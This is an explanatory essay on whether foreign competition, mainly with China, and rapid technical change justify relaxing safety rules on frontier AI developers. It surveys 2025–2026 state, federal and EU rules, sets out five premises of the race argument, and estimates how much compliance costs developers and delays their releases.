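# Do Foreign Competition and Fast Technical Change Justify Relaxing Rules on Frontier AI Developers?

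## Frontier AI developers, the rules on them, and what relaxing those rules means

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023 governments have proposed, and in some places passed, rules meant to keep such models from causing large-scale harm. Industry groups, legislators and officials have urged governments to loosen those rules, delay them or do without them. They argue mainly that rivals abroad, above all in China, would overtake a regulated industry, and that the technology changes too fast for rules to stay useful.

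### Who counts as a frontier developer

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Legislators use it to decide which developers a rule covers because more compute has generally meant a more capable model and a company can estimate the figure before training starts. How well compute still tracks capability is in dispute.

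American law usually sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations used in training. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts both the first training run and any later fine-tuning toward that total. Its heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

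In practice, frontier AI developers are a handful of companies. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that a $500 million test in a federal draft would cover. xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which are subject to China's own rules.

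### Kinds of rule, from lightest to strictest

The lightest kind of rule requires a developer to publish a safety policy. Under SB 53, a large developer must post a "frontier AI framework" online that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law requires it to follow the framework it publishes.

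The next kind of rule requires developers to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, would have given large developers 15 days to report a safety incident to a state office and given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A testing rule goes further because it requires developers to look for problems before anything has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for serious risks, including by attacking them as a hostile user would.

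An audit rule requires someone other than the developer to check the developer's work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Illinois's SB 315 makes such audits compulsory. Legislators have fought hard over audits. According to CSIS, earlier versions of both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required developers to bring in outside evaluators, but neither final text kept the requirement.

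An approval rule forbids release until the government consents. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. A version of the idea returned in spring 2026, after reports that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of a possible executive order that would let models reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump issued in June made the review voluntary.

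Pacing rules are the strictest because they aim to slow the growth of AI capability. A developer could obey every other kind of rule and still train stronger models at full speed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Sen. Bernie Sanders has proposed the most extreme form of pacing rule, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence).

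### The law in December 2026

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Binding on developers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed and amended; starts January 1, 2027 | Not yet |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Began to apply August 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | In force | No; it directs federal agencies |
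| White House legislative framework (March 2026) | Recommendations to Congress | No |
| Executive order on early government access (June 2026) | In force | No; developers may take part |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill before the House | No |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Signed by six companies | No; voluntary |

Most of the rules that legislators have passed are light. A CSIS comparison running to June 2026 found that the heaviest state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature likewise noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and said the law was needed because not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

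SB 53 requires developers to disclose risks and report safety incidents, but it gives no official the power to stop a release. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Roughly every three months, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law also extends whistleblower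 protections.

New York's RAISE Act will be similar once it takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments that Gov. Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 as aligning it with California's law. Unlike California's law, it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS, and it gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, broad authority to write further rules, so developers' duties could grow without a new vote of the legislature.

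The EU's rules cover more models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and regulators can also designate smaller models. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties are legally binding, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with them. As enacted, the Act let the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, and gave models already on sale before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the digital omnibus, to delay the rules for a separate category of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The proposal did not change the starting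 date for general-purpose models.

Congress has passed no comparable statute. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). It also denies certain federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only a court or Congress can cancel a state law; the order cannot. In its framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asks Congress to write the national standard, but the framework has no legal force until Congress does so.

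Under the June order, developers can let the government examine a new model before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing up to 30 days for this in their release schedules. When Forlini (2026) reported on the draft in August, the White House had no plans to publish the details, so outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough the review is. CSIS notes that on June 12 the government used export controls, one of its older, binding powers, to block non-U.S. citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

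The FRONTIER Act is the closest thing to a federal safety statute. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and it would go well beyond SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual independent audit of any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding.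 The bill stops short of an approval rule because developers would not need permission to release a model. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It describes four layers of checking: internal controls on models, an internal team to verify the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former government negotiator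 objects that the signers say only that they "believe" companies "should" adopt the four layers, so nobody could ever show that a company had broken the accord.

The companies have since made their pledges somewhat firmer. On December 3 they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can check whether the companies meet those dates. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

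### What relaxing a rule means

Relaxing a rule means repealing, delaying, narrowing or overriding it, or declining to adopt it. Repeal is the plainest form, as when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. That order, issued by President Biden, had required developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government.

New York both delayed and narrowed its rule. The amendments to the RAISE Act cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, and they postponed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That reason concerns the bill's drafting and doesn't involve Chinese competition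 or the speed of AI. Rules are often relaxed for ordinary reasons like this, and whether those relaxations are justified doesn't depend on the two arguments at issue.

Proposed rules that never become law leave less of a record. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

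Preemption is the overriding of state rules by federal law. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and allows stricter state laws, while a "ceiling" overrides them. The effect of a ceiling therefore depends on how much the federal law itself requires. A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, part of the 2025 budget bill, would have been a ceiling with almost no federal requirements, because no federal safety statute existed to replace the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

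Later proposals have offered something in exchange. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have frozen state laws on building AI models for three years while imposing federal audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Rep. Erin Houchin, one of its backers, defended it by saying America should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China" (quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

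The FRONTIER Act began as a ceiling too. Its July version would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its named targets. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revision that turns the clause into a floor. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July clause would replace California's rules for developers with federal ones, while the revision would let the state keep any that are stricter.

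### Economic and safety regulation

People who argue for relaxing AI rules often point to other industries that did well after deregulation, but much of that history concerns economic regulation, which is a different sort of rule from those on AI. Economic regulation controls prices, decides who may enter a market or limits the lines of business a company may pursue. Safety regulation aims to prevent harm to people outside the transaction. Rules on bank solvency belong with safety regulation, because a failing bank can take down others that never dealt with it. An industry can have both kinds. When Congress began to lift federal control of airline fares and routes in 1978, it kept the rules on whether an aircraft was fit to fly.

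If a government stops setting fares, passengers who dislike the result can choose another airline, and competition may serve them better than the regulator did. A town that loses its water supply to an AI-assisted cyberattack can't protect itself by switching developers, because it was never the developer's customer, and competition for customers gives the developer little reason to protect it. Cheaper air travel after 1978 is therefore weak evidence for dropping a rule on testing AI models. All the AI rules described above are safety regulation, but they can have economic side effects, such as costing a small company more than it can afford. California's legislature cited that concern when it limited SB 53 to frontier developers.

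### The two arguments

The argument from foreign rivals is that a rule that binds American developers but not Chinese ones slows the Americans down and lets the Chinese catch up or pass them. On this view, a Chinese lead would do more harm than the rule prevents, so the government should relax the rule.

According to the argument from fast technical change, legislators and regulators need years to write a rule while AI models change within months, so the rule soon misses the real dangers and burdens harmless work. On this view, governments should relax such rules or wait to make them, and meanwhile leave safety to the developers, who understand the technology best.

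## The argument from foreign rivals and its five premises

People who cite competition with China to oppose rules on AI developers rarely claim that AI is harmless. Brookings' *The global AI race*, an essay from the weeks before President Trump took office in January 2025, is a careful example. It accepts that AI carries risks and supports narrow laws against clear harms such as sexual deepfakes. But it also argues that existing statutes cover many of the harms, that reporting duties burden start-ups and divert money from research, and that the American military has long drawn on technology that private companies developed first. It concludes that Congress could weaken the country by regulating in haste. The essay also relied on the claim that AI progress seemed to be slowing. That turned out to be wrong, but the rest of the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

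### The five premises

To get from there to relaxing a particular rule, a defender needs five premises:

1. The rule slows developers enough to matter.
2. The time that developers save without the rule becomes a lead that lasts long enough to matter.
3. No similar rule binds the rival, and the rival would not slow down in return.
4. Being ahead brings more safety or other benefit than the rule does.
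5. There is no cheaper way to stay ahead.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and Congress is considering a rule that would make developers test each model for two months before release. An opponent says that the rule would cut the lead to four months, so Congress should reject it. Taking away any one premise breaks this reasoning:

- If developers can run the tests while they do other work on the release, the rule costs no time and the lead stays at six months (premise 1).
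- If Chinese developers copy each American model within weeks of its release, releasing it earlier only lets them copy it earlier (premise 2).
- If China requires two months of testing as well, or would do so once America did, both sides slow down equally and the gap doesn't change (premise 3).
- If the tests would have caught a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals, and the extra two months bring only some export sales, the country is worse off without the rule (premise 4).
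- If Congress can win back the two months by connecting data centers to the power grid faster, it can have both the rule and the lead (premise 5).

If a premise is false, foreign competition is not a reason to drop the tests. There might still be good reason to drop them, for example if they are useless.

Doubts about the separate premises also compound. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, would put the chance of all five at about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). The premises aren't independent, however. If AI soon became able to improve itself quickly, for instance, a short lead might both last and bring great power, so premises 2 and 4 would tend to be true together. A defender can also reply that a one-in-three chance of handing China a decisive advantage is bad enough to act on. That is a fair reply, but most rules on frontier developers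 exist to prevent unlikely disasters, so the same reasoning also supports keeping them.

### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that nations must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri identifies three assumptions behind this belief and rejects them all: that a burst of speed produces a durable lead (premise 2), that rules slow developers enough to matter (premise 1), and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than lightly governed AI takes away (premise 4). Abiri calls premise 1 "Low Drag", which is confusing because the assumption is that rules cause a lot of drag.

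Premises 3 and 5 are additions, though Abiri discusses China's rules, mainly as evidence about delay. Premise 3 covers the rival's conduct separately because a rule can slow American developers badly and still leave the gap unchanged if Chinese developers face an equal delay. A rival can also respond to deregulation. Abiri finds a narrower form of the argument from foreign rivals in Beijing, and if each government relaxes its rules because of the other, both lose the protection and neither gains ground. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Premise 5 is needed because a lead can be real, lasting and valuable and still not justify relaxing a safety rule, if the government could get the same lead by giving up less.

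Abiri also criticizes a broader view than many defenders hold. In the Regulation Sacrifice, every extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. The Brookings author, who supports some targeted laws, doesn't go that far, and people can object to one badly designed rule without believing this. Testing the five premises against one rule at a time is therefore fairer. They could hold for a rule that forbids release without government approval but not for a duty to publish a safety policy.

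### Four fears about falling behind

The premises that matter most depend on what people fear a rival's lead would bring.

In the commercial version of the argument, the fear is that foreign companies would take customers, revenue and investment. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this kind of race to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The commercial version depends on premises 1 and 2, because a rule that costs little to follow won't drive many customers away, and a brief delay does little damage if they come back. Premise 3 is partly false wherever a rule covers everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's AI Act does. A Chinese company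 that wants European customers has to comply with it too. Premise 4 is the hardest to defend, because it means weighing lost sales against the deaths or sabotage that a rule might prevent.

The military version of the argument concerns who would win a war or could credibly threaten one. Premise 4 is easier to defend here, because the harm from defeat could outweigh almost any benefit of a testing rule. Premise 1 is harder to defend. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the winner would be the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest and best. If Wang was right, an army's speed in adopting AI matters at least as much as which country has the strongest model, and a rule on releasing models to the public may hardly affect that speed. Premise 5 can also be challenged, because legislators could exempt military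 use and keep the rule for everything else.

Other people fear that a rival's values will be built into the AI that the world uses. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI contrasted AI built on democratic principles with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). They worry that schools, newspapers and governments in other countries could come to depend on models that repeat Chinese censorship. This version of the argument needs a particular form of premise 2, that countries that adopt American models early will stay with them. It also assumes that countries choose the most capable model. A ministry buying AI for its schools may care more about price, in which case a subsidy would promote democratic values more than relaxing a safety rule would.

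The last version concedes the most to safety. It assumes that AI may become so dangerous that a responsible leader ought to slow down, but that a leader can do this only if it is far enough ahead. It concludes that a country should build up a lead now and use it to slow down later. Abiri's summary of the Regulation Sacrifice, "win first, tidy up later", comes close to this. This version depends most on premise 2, because the lead has to last until AI becomes that dangerous, and on premise 3, because a large lead is less necessary if a rival would slow down in return. At most it supports delaying a rule, since the leader will eventually need some way to make its developers slow down.

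It also assumes that the leader will use its lead to slow down. One recent episode casts doubt on this. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a joint slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. Trump treated the lead as a reason to keep going, replying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

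### How the argument entered AI policy

American technology companies were using the argument before there were any rules on frontier AI. On April 10, 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users. When Sen. Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help, Zuckerberg supported simpler privacy notices, more control for users and special consent for face recognition. But he said American companies still needed to be able to innovate in such areas, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018). A press photographer captured his notes, which included a similar reply in case a senator proposed splitting up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

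The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gives examples of the argument from the next few years. In 2021 CCIA, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, opposed a set of House antitrust bills on national security grounds. In 2022 a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said a federal privacy bill could hurt American companies in a "global race with China". None of these bills dealt with catastrophic risks from AI.

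The same reasoning then appeared in debates over AI safety. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to national rivalry. But one of them, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned senators not to copy the regulations that China had put in place. This warning presupposes that China does regulate AI, which is in tension with premise 3.

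In 2024 California's SB 1047 drew the first large campaign of this kind against a frontier AI rule. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and opponents predicted that it would make California and the United States less competitive, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor that clear federal rules would help the country keep its advantage over China and advance democratic values. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. That warning covers moves to other American states as well as abroad, so a federal rule would address much of it.

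In 2025 the argument became government policy. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, Sacks praised Trump for revoking President Biden's AI order and complained that it had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", which is premise 3 almost word for word. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on February 11 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and warned European allies against partnering with authoritarian regimes.

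The companies' submissions on the White House's AI Action Plan followed in March. OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state laws could weaken competitiveness and national security. It proposed replacing them with a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models. Anthropic used similar language about American dominance but asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models.

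Trump has since used the argument against even voluntary measures. On May 21, 2026, he called off the signing of an early version of the June order on model reviews about three hours before the ceremony, according to Lawfare. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. In Ireland on September 13, he said "whoever wins AI wins", a phrase he repeated that day, AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a milder case at about the same time. He wanted some guardrails but called losing the edge to China a national security threat.

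On November 19 Trump told leaders at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard. Days earlier his administration had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. Such restrictions matter for premise 5 because they are another way of protecting a lead, one that requires no change to safety rules.

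Europeans have their own version, in which the United States is a rival too. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission a report on competitiveness that listed heavy regulation among the reasons Europe trailed America and China in technology. In April 2025 the Commission published a plan to make the EU a global leader in AI, and also asked how it could reduce the AI Act's burden on smaller companies. In November it proposed the delays in the digital omnibus. The European fear is mostly commercial, and Europe has no lead to protect at the frontier, so for premise 2 its supporters have to show that lighter rules would let European developers catch up.

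### Whose interest the argument serves

Many critics respond to the argument by questioning the motives of the people who make it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the charge that many who promote the idea of a race stand to gain directly, through investments and looser rules. There is good evidence that companies use the argument selectively. Transformer, drawing on a forthcoming study of the industry's lobbying, reports that OpenAI's 2025 submission mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data.

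Companies also disagree about how to respond to the rivalry, and their positions tend to suit their businesses. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, said in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". At the same event, Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology.

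A speaker's stated reason may not be the real one, either. One person familiar with Trump's decision in May told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). If so, evidence about China would not have changed the decision.

But supporters of regulation have interests too. Sacks said that Amodei's call for a slowdown looked like "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals, and that developers also wanted to avoid liability for a damaging cyberattack. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. If self-interest were enough to refute an argument, much of the case for regulation would fail along with the case against it.

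A person's motive for making the argument doesn't make its premises false. Zuckerberg's stake in Facebook, for example, had no bearing on whether Chinese companies were ahead in face recognition. Critics do better to attack the premises. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) does this, contending that the contest with China isn't a race and wouldn't be worth running if it were. Still, the argument is used selectively. A company that opposes a safety rule because America must stay ahead should be willing to support other ways of staying ahead, even costly ones, or explain why they wouldn't work. Nvidia's allies have offered the explanation that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. They may be right, but the claim needs evidence.

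A speaker's self-interest matters most when outsiders have to take the speaker's word. Anyone can read China's regulations or compare Chinese and American models, so it hardly matters who brings them up. Self-interest matters more when a developer estimates how much a rule would slow it down, because the developer holds most of the evidence and benefits if legislators believe a high figure.

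## How much safety rules slow a developer

Developers seldom publish figures on how much a rule slows them down. Most estimates come from advocates for or against regulation, and official estimates mostly count what a law costs the government. Both camps' estimates of what current rules cost are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Delay is a bigger threat to a developer's speed than expense, because a rule that costs almost nothing to follow can still hold up a release for months.

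### What compliance costs

California's official analyses of SB 53 cover only the state's costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected the Department of Justice to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff to review incident reports and enforce the law. It did not estimate developers' costs, even though the bill then required annual outside audits from 2030. By September legislators had removed the audit requirement and sent the incident reports to a different office, yet the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the committee's figures. The closest it came to an estimate for developers was quoting the bill's co-sponsors, who called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

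New York's amended RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, requires large developers to share the full cost of the state office that administers it. If that office cost $2 million a year, as California expected for its own Department of Justice, and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000. That is less than 0.1 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a company a "large" developer. The act also lets a developer meet its main reporting duty with a system card, a document on a model's abilities and test results that the major developers already publish.

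Rinehart (2025), an opponent of the bill, used several leading language models to estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply with the June 2025 version. The estimates, reported in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. The method is weak because the estimates are guesses, and Rinehart takes their wide spread as a sign that the bill's costs are unpredictable. But even the highest estimate is low for companies of this size. A California regulatory analysis quoted in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* put lawyers' wages at $100.61 an hour. At three times that rate, 2,810 hours would cost about $850,000. The June 2025 version was also stricter, with compulsory audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, neither of which is in the amended act.

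Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2025), a supporter's clause-by-clause reading of the bill, reaches a similar view of how much it would require. Mowshowitz argues that most affected developers already did most of what the bill required, and that the main addition would be publishing their planned tests in advance. He adds that a safety incident report could be two sentences long.

The most detailed estimate is for Europe. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest duties then under negotiation for general-purpose models, which came from a European Parliament draft. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff, at San Francisco salaries, for at least three months of testing. It also included technical documentation, a quality management system, and an outside evaluation that the model would fail once and have to repeat. The total was about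 €824,000, or 1.34 percent of the investment in the model, for a model trained with 10^24 operations, and about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent, for one at the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The percentage falls because the investment grows about 33-fold between the two sizes, while the cost of compliance less than doubles.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its method pushes the percentage down because it counts the full price of the chips toward a single model, although a developer can reuse them for the next one. Even if the true share were ten times as high, it would be only 0.7 percent at the American threshold.

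A better official figure doesn't seem to exist. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the EU's Code of Practice says only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". The article also cites an estimate by Germany's statistics office of roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but that estimate is for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promises savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That sum covers all businesses and the whole digital omnibus, so little can be inferred from it about frontier developers.

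The blogger Scott Alexander, who favors AI safety rules, arrived at a higher figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test frontier models, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. Because companies pay more than nonprofits, he supposed that a developer would spend $25 million on the same work, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. But people at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and they suggested 1 percent of training costs in all. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the rules he expected safety advocates to seek next, outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

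Alexander's estimate of 1 to 2 percent comes from a few informal conversations. It is still the most useful figure for testing premise 1, because it is meant to cover more than paperwork and is far higher than The Future Society's estimate for models of this size.

### From money to days

A share of training cost doesn't tell a legislator how much of a lead a rule would use up. For that, Astral Codex Ten offers a rough conversion: having ten times as much compute as a rival is worth about one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, then

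days lost = D × log10(1 / (1 − c))

where D is the number of days that a tenfold advantage is worth (365 to 730) and c is the share of compute that the developer loses. For a 2 percent loss, the logarithm is about 0.0088, which gives 3 to 6 days.

| Share of compute lost | Delay if tenfold compute is worth 12 months | Delay if it is worth 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
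| 2% | 3.2 days | 6.4 days |
| 10% | 17 days | 33 days |
| 50% | 110 days | 220 days |

If Alexander is right about the cost, current rules and the next round together would delay American developers by less than a week. If the cost is five times his estimate, the delay would be between two weeks and a month. A delay that long might matter in a very close race, but few people would call it decisive.

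The formula gives a constant delay. A developer that gives up 2 percent of its compute on every model stays 3 to 6 days behind where it would have been. The delay would grow over time if the missing compute also slowed the research that makes later models better.

More seriously, the formula assumes that a developer can turn every burden into money and money into compute. That doesn't hold for skilled staff or legal uncertainty. Alexander mentions that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion, so a company that moves five of its best people to compliance may lose more than their salaries. A company that can't tell what a law requires may also hold a model back as a precaution, and that delay won't appear in any budget. This uncertainty was a fair objection to the early RAISE bill, which would have left courts to decide what counted as an "unreasonable"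 risk. The amended act mostly holds a developer to the framework the developer wrote.

The largest omission is the delay to a model's release. The Future Society assumes that testers would need three months for a model trained with 10^24 operations and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, or 5.3 months at 10^26. It budgets only about €644,000 for those 5.3 months. But if testing could start only after training ended, and nobody could use the model until testing was finished, the release would be delayed by more than five months. If testers worked on early versions during training, there might be no delay.

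A rule therefore slows a release only if it adds to the longest chain of tasks that a developer has to finish first. SB 53 and the RAISE Act add little to that chain, since both let a developer publish its risk summary on the day of release. Developers that release often may be slowed more, because the duty to publish applies again to each substantially modified model. R Street Institute's letter *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* made this objection to the original New York bill. It argued that fixed paperwork before each deployment fits badly with the rapid testing and refinement that developers use to improve their models.

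Rules that make developers wait can cause much longer delays. A 45-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act would delay a model by more than the table's highest figure for a 10 percent loss of compute, and even the voluntary review under President Trump's June 2026 order could take up to 30 days. Most developers would never face a suspension, which the bill reserves for emergencies. But provisions like these are better evidence that safety rules slow developers down than the work of writing reports is.

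A delayed release doesn't always delay progress, because while a finished model waits for approval, its developer can train the next one and use the finished one for its own research. The company does lose sales during that time, which matters if the concern is commercial competition from foreign rivals. The delay matters less if the concern is military, especially if the government gets the model early.

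### Launches delayed or withheld

If safety rules slowed frontier developers much, there should be models that came out late because of them. Clear cases are hard to find. The best-known delays have come from European privacy and competition law:

- Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks.
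- Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information.
- Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its next Llama models, which could process images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main dispute there was over training on users' personal data.
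- Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024 and cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It released them the following spring.

These cases confirm that regulation can keep AI products from customers for months. They also support the complaint about legal uncertainty, because Meta and Apple acted before any regulator had ruled against the products. But they are weak evidence for premise 1, because none of the laws addressed catastrophic risk, and each company had already built its product and was selling it or about to sell it elsewhere. The delays affected European customers but hardly slowed the companies' progress toward better models.

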